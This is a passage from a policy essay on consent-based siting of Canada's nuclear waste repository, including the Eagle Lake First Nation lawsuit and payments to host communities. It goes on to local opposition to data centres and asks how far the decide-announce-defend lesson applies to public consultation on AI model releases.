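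The most serious challenge comes from Eagle Lake First Nation, which has about 675 members. In its *Notice of Application* (2024), filed in the Federal Court three weeks after the NWMO's decision, it argues that the site is in its territory too. One chief signed Treaty 3 in 1873 on behalf of the people who are now Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake. The two First Nations have had separate chiefs since about 1932, but their harvesting areas still overlap and many families belong to both.

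According to the filing, Eagle Lake met the NWMO at least ten times between 2017 and 2024 and repeatedly asked to be recognized as a host. The NWMO gave it money to study the project but never offered it a hosting agreement or explained how it decided who was a host. Eagle Lake alleges that the NWMO did not recognize it as a host because its members had doubts about the repository. If that is true, the NWMO got consent partly by choosing whom to ask. The NWMO has told reporters that it chose the site "following extensive technical study and community engagement" and, as NWOnewswatch reports, that it has "always been open to engaging with any First Nation interested in this project." Neither statement explains why only one of the two nations got a vote.

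Eagle Lake's argument about distance is weak. It puts its reserve 79 kilometres from the site and calls this only marginally farther than Ignace or Wabigoon Lake, but the NWMO's figure for Ignace is 35 kilometres, and Lowey puts Wabigoon Lake about 20 kilometres downstream. The claim about shared territory is much stronger, because a reserve boundary is a poor guide to where people hunt, fish and hold treaty rights.

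Just before the site decision, the Assembly of First Nations, a national organisation, urged the NWMO to seek consent from every affected First Nation, including those in the same watershed and along the transport routes, according to Policy Options (2025). The chiefs of Grand Council Treaty #3, which represents First Nations across the region, passed a resolution against storing nuclear waste near Ignace. Nipissing First Nation wrote that the NWMO was using one nation as "a moral and political shield" for a project that affects many, in a submission quoted by Link2Build's *Ontario's proposed nuclear waste repository must obtain consent* (2026).

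Brennain Lloyd of Northwatch, a group that opposes the repository, told a webinar that two or three trucks a day would carry fuel an average of 1,700 kilometres for at least fifty years. People along the route would bear some of the risk, but they had no vote and, unlike Ignace, would get no hosting agreement.

A veto for every community on the route would probably make any central repository impossible, and the fuel would stay where it is. The communities around the reactors, including Saugeen Ojibway Nation, never voted to keep it forever either. People on the route have a good claim to a say over containers, roads and emergency plans, but a much weaker claim to stop the project. First Nations with rights at the site itself are in a different position. In 2018 the NWMO committed to seeking free, prior and informed consent, the standard in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.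 The declaration applies this standard to hazardous waste on Indigenous "lands or territories" and does not limit it to the nearest reserve.

### Who ran the search, and who got paid

Ontario Power Generation, New Brunswick Power, Hydro-Québec and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited paid for the NWMO's C$187 million budget in 2024, Lowey reports. The public cannot use access-to-information law to see the NWMO's records. It makes sense for the companies that made the waste to pay for its disposal, but the government could have collected the same money and given it to an independent agency. Instead, it let the companies run the search, which the Seaborn panel had warned against. Defenders of the process include Rumina Velshi, a former head of the federal nuclear regulator, who said at a webinar sponsored by the nuclear industry that the NWMO "clearly sets the benchmark on how to do it right".

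Critics also object to payments made before communities had decided whether to host a site. A director of a group opposed to the South Bruce site said that the municipality had received more than C$25 million from the NWMO since 2012. Lac des Mille Lacs First Nation told federal reviewers that the payments far exceeded what neutral engagement required, and that they seemed "a decisive factor in securing local acquiescence."

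The results give that claim only limited support. South Bruce took the money for twelve years, and its residents split almost evenly. Eagle Lake took study funding for more than four years and then sued. Ignace is a harder case, because its agreement is worth roughly C$140,000 per resident over 80 years, and it is hard to believe this had no effect on a small, remote township. But a much smaller offer from the NWMO would have looked stingy beside a C$26 billion project.

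The money has become more visible since the decision. In May 2026 Ignace announced a lump sum of C$10 million under its agreement, according to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), which reprints an American Nuclear Society report. The NWMO is also putting C$50 million into a visitor and research centre in Ignace, according to World Nuclear News' *NWMO reveals design for Centre of Expertise* (2026). In March 2025 Wabigoon Lake's members received individual payouts from a "milestone payment" to their government. The terms of that nation's agreement are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether members expected the payouts when they voted. A First Nation has good reasons to keep its finances private, but the secrecy makes it harder to answer the charge that the NWMO bought the result.

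### The federal review and the courts

On 5 January 2026 the NWMO's first project description opened the planning phase of a federal impact assessment. It drew nearly 900 comments, including submissions from 22 First Nations. The description had not mentioned Indigenous or regional opposition, and the NWMO's later response to the comments did not directly address whether other First Nations had a right to refuse. The assessment itself formally began on 3 July, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project* (2026). Under the timetable in early 2025, the NWMO would get approval in 2030 and a construction licence in 2033, and the first fuel would arrive between 2040 and 2045.

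Eagle Lake had asked for a pause in the review until the court ruled. Its lawyer, Kate Kempton, told a reporter that the more money goes into a project, the harder it becomes for a judge to end it. According to The Narwhal, the agency answered that once the planning phase had started, only the NWMO, the proponent Eagle Lake was suing, could suspend the time limit.

As of mid-January 2026, the court had not set a hearing date. Canadian Lawyer's *Eagle Lake First Nation v. The Attorney General of Canada et al* lists the case as ongoing, with Wabigoon Lake now among the respondents. Eagle Lake and Wabigoon Lake signed a treaty as one people but are now on opposite sides of the case.

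A ruling in another case has since made Eagle Lake's task harder. Kebaowek First Nation had challenged the federal regulator's approval of a near-surface facility for low-level waste at Chalk River, near Ottawa. A judge agreed that the regulator should have consulted the First Nation in line with the UN declaration, but the Federal Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 16 October 2026. According to *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* (Mach, 2026), the court held that Canada's 2021 statute on the declaration guides how Parliament should change its laws but does not add the declaration's standards to existing ones.

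Eagle Lake relies partly on that statute. It also relies on the constitutional duty to consult, procedural fairness, and the NWMO's promise that no repository would go ahead without its host's informed consent. The October ruling does not defeat those arguments, and the last seems the most promising because Eagle Lake is asking the court to hold the NWMO to its own commitment.

Meanwhile the federal government may speed up approval. In June it referred the repository to its Major Projects Office for possible listing as a project of national interest under the Building Canada Act. The government says a listing would shift the regulatory focus "from 'whether' the project should proceed to 'how' it will proceed" (World Nuclear News, *Canadian repository put forward for federal support*, 2026). It must consult affected Indigenous peoples before it lists a project.

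A listing would change what the 2024 votes meant. Wabigoon Lake's members agreed to assessments of whether the site was suitable, and a listing would signal Ottawa's answer before those assessments were finished. The Nation would still have its own regulatory process, but Ignace and the neighbours would be left discussing only conditions. Lloyd also fears that, because the official notice describes a 160-year project, the review would ignore what happens to the waste afterwards (Law, 2026, *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project*).

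Reactions in the region are mixed. Your Kenora's *Two groups have different feelings on DGR designation* reports that the Northwestern Ontario Municipal Association welcomed the possible listing, while the coalition We the Nuclear Free North called it a betrayal of public trust. In October the council of Dryden, a city about 55 kilometres from the site, decided to ask the government not to list the project. Dryden has not opposed the repository itself, but it expects the project to strain the services it provides to surrounding towns, and it has no hosting agreement to help pay for them. The government has extended the deadline for public comment from 26 October to 15 January 2027, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026).

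## What the siting history is used to argue about AI

Hardly anyone seems to have used the history of nuclear waste siting in an argument about AI. The many writers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history mostly discuss weapons, treaties and safety regulators, and the many who want the public to have more say over AI seldom mention nuclear waste.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. They fall into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None is about choosing a site or giving its neighbours a say. The search keywords Hatz lists include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about waste or siting, so the review may have missed work on those subjects. The closest work it includes is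 a 2021 study by Zaidi and Dafoe of the failed postwar plans for international control of atomic energy, which warns that secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. Critics of decide–announce–defend make a similar argument, but Zaidi and Dafoe were writing about great-power diplomacy.

Other works come close to applying the siting history to AI governance. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses the history of nuclear weapons, biotechnology and polygraph tests to argue for democratic oversight of AI. Aditi Verma of the University of Michigan co-wrote the fusion paper by Kawamoto and colleagues, which criticises decide–announce–defend by name, and has also written about AI. But *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) is about AI used inside the nuclear industry, and *What Communities Want* (Abdussami, Shen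 and colleagues, 2025) is about using AI to help site nuclear waste.

Hatz argues that a nuclear comparison can be useful even when the cases are very different, because it supplies vocabulary and warnings about what has failed. Such a warning applies to AI only if the cause of the failure is present there too. Decide–announce–defend failed for nuclear waste largely because opponents could delay or stop the project. Opponents can often do the same to a data centre, but usually not to an AI model.

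### Data centres

Data centres, which are buildings full of computers that store data or run AI systems, have sites and neighbours, so the comparison with nuclear waste siting is close. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026), a paper from the California Institute of Technology, describes almost the same sequence as decide–announce–defend, though it never mentions the term or nuclear waste. Developers are racing each other for computing capacity and want as few surprises as possible. They use non-disclosure agreements, opaque ownership and fast-track approvals, which can hide even the basic features of a project until the major decisions have been made. The developers O'Hare described kept quiet mainly to secure the land, whereas data centre developers are mostly trying to save time.

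Kassir thinks critics put too much weight on fairness and overlook a practical reason to involve residents, who know things about a place that outsiders can't easily find out. A data centre's demands also depend on choices that are still open early on. A cooling system that saves water may use much more electricity in hot weather, so a town short of water should want a different design from a town with a weak grid. This is the case for negotiating the design, as the Belgian partnerships did, before anyone votes yes or no.

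Kassir warns that a community's leverage falls sharply once a project has its approvals and the utility has agreed to supply it. In many places the zoning rules already allow data centres on industrial land, so a town council may have little power to refuse one. Kassir advises changing those rules before a developer arrives.

Residents of Potters Bar, a commuter town of about 22,500 people north of London, argued over plans for a very large data centre without knowing who would run it. A joint venture applied to build it in September 2024, and four months later the council granted outline permission, which settled that it could be built and roughly how big it would be. In October 2025 Equinix, an American company, bought the site and announced a £3.9 billion investment.

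For *Responsible Data-Centre Siting*, Peeroo and Wolf (2026) commissioned a telephone survey of 204 adults in the town and interviewed 18 people. Of those surveyed, 62 percent opposed the data centre, 8 percent supported it, and 61 percent felt that decision-makers and developers gave their views no consideration. Interviewees said the council had sent 775 notification letters. The council's documents placed the site in South Mimms, so some residents assumed the plan concerned the motorway services there. One interviewee called the consultation "a fait accompli". The survey took place 17 months after the council gave permission, so it can't show whether feeling ignored made people oppose the project or opposing it made them feel ignored.

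National polling suggests that a better procedure would not be enough. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned its use of resources such as water and energy, and others mentioned pollution, traffic and higher bills. Lack of a say was not among the reasons Gallup reported. But Gallup asked about a hypothetical data centre, so there was no actual decision from which respondents could feel excluded.

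### What the local votes show

Americans have since voted on real data centres, and on 3 November 2026 they went against them in 40 of 41 local measures, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). McCauley (2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*) counts 46 of 47 for the year up to 13 November. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a stricter review of large projects by 325 to 105. That result did not affect the large data centre already planned there, and the mayor objected to treating the vote as a referendum on data centres (Greenwood 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

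These results somewhat exaggerate the opposition. More than half the measures started as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so opponents often chose where to hold the vote. But an exit poll that Stanciuc cites found that 76 percent of voters would oppose a data centre in their community, close to Gallup's figure.

The votes also differed in legal effect. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Piqua, Ohio, recalled its mayor and two commissioners for backing a data centre planned by Meta. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 percent voted no, but the referendum was only advisory, according to Miller (2026), in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*.

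A ban gives a town the veto of consent-based siting without the volunteering or the site studies, and it blocks projects that residents might have accepted on good terms. Some places are trying something closer to the full process. Fortune (2026) reports that Merrillville, Indiana, declared a one-year moratorium so that it could learn from a data centre going up next door. Port Washington, Wisconsin, must now win a referendum before it offers incentives to future projects, according to SustainAbility's *Community Permission*. Amsterdam halted new data centres in 2019 and later replaced the halt with efficiency rules, size limits and designated zones. Geographical cites this as proof that the industry can survive democratic control.

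The most serious objection to relying on local consent is that towns are much weaker than the companies. Gradient Flow's *Why Data Centers Became the Face of the AI Backlash* describes a small township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled. At Potters Bar, residents had to read planning documents in their spare time and raise money for experts. One interviewee with experience of other planning disputes said that consultants were reluctant to work for residents because most of their potential clients were developers. The podcast Computer Says Maybe discusses case studies in which researchers found it almost impossible even to learn which companies were behind the projects.

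This is a good reason to strengthen local consent rather than give up on it. Sweden funded critics of its repository, and a state could likewise fund critics of a data centre proposed for a town. It could also give the town a statutory right to refuse, which would be harder to overturn in court than a zoning decision.

Proposals for a social licence are vaguer. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (2026) warns that the industry could lose its licence if it leaves local concerns unaddressed. DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, groups of people chosen by lot to study a question and make recommendations. Its *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* offers assemblies of residents as a model and cites one in New York that discussed the reuse of data during the Covid-19 pandemic. An assembly would improve the discussion, but unless somebody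 has agreed to be bound by its recommendations, the developer can declare that it has a social licence and carry on.

Used nuclear fuel already exists and has to go somewhere, but a country can decide to build fewer data centres, which strengthens the residents' position. Many of the people interviewed at Potters Bar accepted that Britain needs some data centres, but asked how many and for what. The government had designated data centres Critical National Infrastructure in September 2024, which some interviewees saw as a way to assert the need without proving it. Minnesotans made a similar complaint about power plants in the 1970s.

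### An AI model in three steps

Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model. Its staff have privately chosen the training data, which requests the model should refuse, which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept. The company announces the model, publishes a report on its safety tests and opens it to customers the same day. When critics object, the company explains its reasoning and fixes some of the faults they find.

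The public can still change a good deal. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten its filters, retrain it, restrict who may use it or withdraw it altogether, all of which is much easier than digging up a repository. But if the company has published the weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own machines, it can't recall the copies. Outsiders are also too late to argue about whether anyone should have built the model or which risks were acceptable, like the opponents at Seabrook, who got the cooling water moved but couldn't get the plant moved.

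AI companies release models by the same steps as decide–announce–defend, but the outcome is usually different. One person's campaign against a release barely changes the chance that it goes ahead, and the harm it might prevent is spread over millions of people, so by O'Hare's reasoning few will think the campaign worth the effort. A company can therefore decide, announce and defend one model after another without the delays that ruined nuclear developers. The siting history gives it a strong practical reason to consult people about a data centre, but a much weaker one to consult them about a model. The argument for consulting them about models has to rest mostly on fairness and on the mistakes that outsiders might catch.

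A final practical reason to involve the public in decisions about AI models is that people who can't vote on a model can vote on the data centre that runs it. Gallup found that some people opposed data centres because they were worried about AI itself. Goldman Sachs, which Stanciuc cites, estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity. If companies leave the public out of decisions about models, some people may express their anger by opposing data centres in planning disputes.

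### Can any consultation bind the decision?

Many writers argue for public participation in AI on general democratic grounds. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, complains that companies are building the future "without the people we are building it for". Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, uses cases from France and Brazil to explore how to combine public participation with expert oversight. The difficulty is finding a form of participation that can change a decision.

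Company consultations give the public the most direct route to the people who make the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have experimented with public input, which DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* calls "promising, but constrained". *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI labs, found that participation was expensive and piecemeal, and that it "confers no decision-making power to participants". Labs may have improved since, but a company that runs its own consultation still decides what to ask and can ignore the results.

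Anyone can respond when a government asks for comments, and the government could turn those comments into law, but it rarely does. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited citizens to comment on the risks of AI. They concluded that much of what citizens said was lost when officials turned the comments into policy. Comments also tend to arrive after officials have framed the question, which was the weakness of the old hearings on power plants.

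Citizens' assemblies have the best record of producing decisions, although not on AI. In July 2024 the Paris city council adopted a bill on homelessness that the city's permanent citizens' assembly had written. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext describes the process in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection of essays by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues. Assembly members met politicians and civil servants three times, worked 43 ideas into 20 measures, and approved the text unanimously. The council had written the assembly into its own rules in 2021, which made the assembly's work harder to ignore.

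The council still had the final vote, and it could pass the bill because it had authority over the subject. An assembly on AI models would need a partner with similar authority. A city council can't stop a model release, and a company has no obligation to listen to an assembly. The assembly's recommendations would be binding only if a legislature or regulator adopted them, or if the company promised in advance to follow them.

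In the siting history, Ontario Power Generation made a promise of that kind to the Saugeen Ojibway Nation and kept it. But the province owned the utility, and no rival was waiting to build the same repository a few months later.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI model has no single host community. Canada had trouble deciding which First Nations should have a vote on even one repository, and a widely used model affects people in almost every country. If every affected group had a veto, nobody could release a model. Smaller decisions do have identifiable hosts. A school, hospital or workforce can decide whether to accept a particular use of AI, and a national government can keep a model off its market. But these refusals offer little protection against someone abroad who uses the model for a cyberattack.

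Speed is a harder problem. The Canadian search took 14 years from its opening to the choice of a site, whereas AI companies overtake each other in months. DemNext points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. If a company stopped for a long public study, a competitor might release a similar model in the meantime, leaving the public with the same risks and no say over them.

One reply is that an assembly could meet well before a release, rather than in the weeks leading up to it, to agree on the values a model should follow and the risks that would justify holding it back. It could meet again after the release to review what the company did. Paris has a modest version of this second step, a commitment to review progress on the homelessness bill after a year.

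When people decide on values beforehand, they may choose ones too broad to settle anything. Kawamoto and colleagues saw this when they brought 22 local residents and 34 engineering students together to design an imaginary fusion plant. The highest-ranked values were "integrity" and "respect", which almost any developer would claim to have. The participants were much more specific when they discussed the building itself, and asked for things such as public access. An assembly on AI would probably do better to discuss concrete cases than a list of principles. It could consider, for example, whether a company should release a model that gives a novice real help with a cyberattack.

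Secrecy limits what an assembly could examine. Critics in Sweden could test claims about copper corrosion publicly, but a full account of how a model helps an attacker might help other attackers. A small group could see such evidence in confidence, or the public could set the acceptable level of risk and leave vetted specialists to judge whether a model meets it. Either way, the public would have to trust people whose evidence it can't see. But much of what AI companies keep secret is ordinary commercial information, and the danger of helping attackers doesn't justify withholding it.

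Finally, some people would say that the public already consents through elected legislatures. Voters choose representatives, who can regulate AI companies or leave them alone, and a few hundred people chosen by lot have no mandate to overrule those representatives. Barry and colleagues' collection largely accepts this argument and presents assemblies as a complement to elected bodies.

The argument for leaving the decision to elected representatives is stronger for AI models than it was for nuclear waste. An elected Congress chose Yucca Mountain and still failed to build there, but Nevada's complaint was that the other states had ganged up on it. A law on AI models would mostly affect the same electorate that chose the legislature. Leaving the decision to representatives doesn't help people in other countries, who live with the model and have no vote.

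It also depends on the legislature having decided something. If no law covers a release, that absence is weak evidence that voters agreed to the release. In the exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, so voters can clearly express concern about AI through elections. But elections are a much worse way for a company or a regulator to learn which risks people would accept in return for which benefits.
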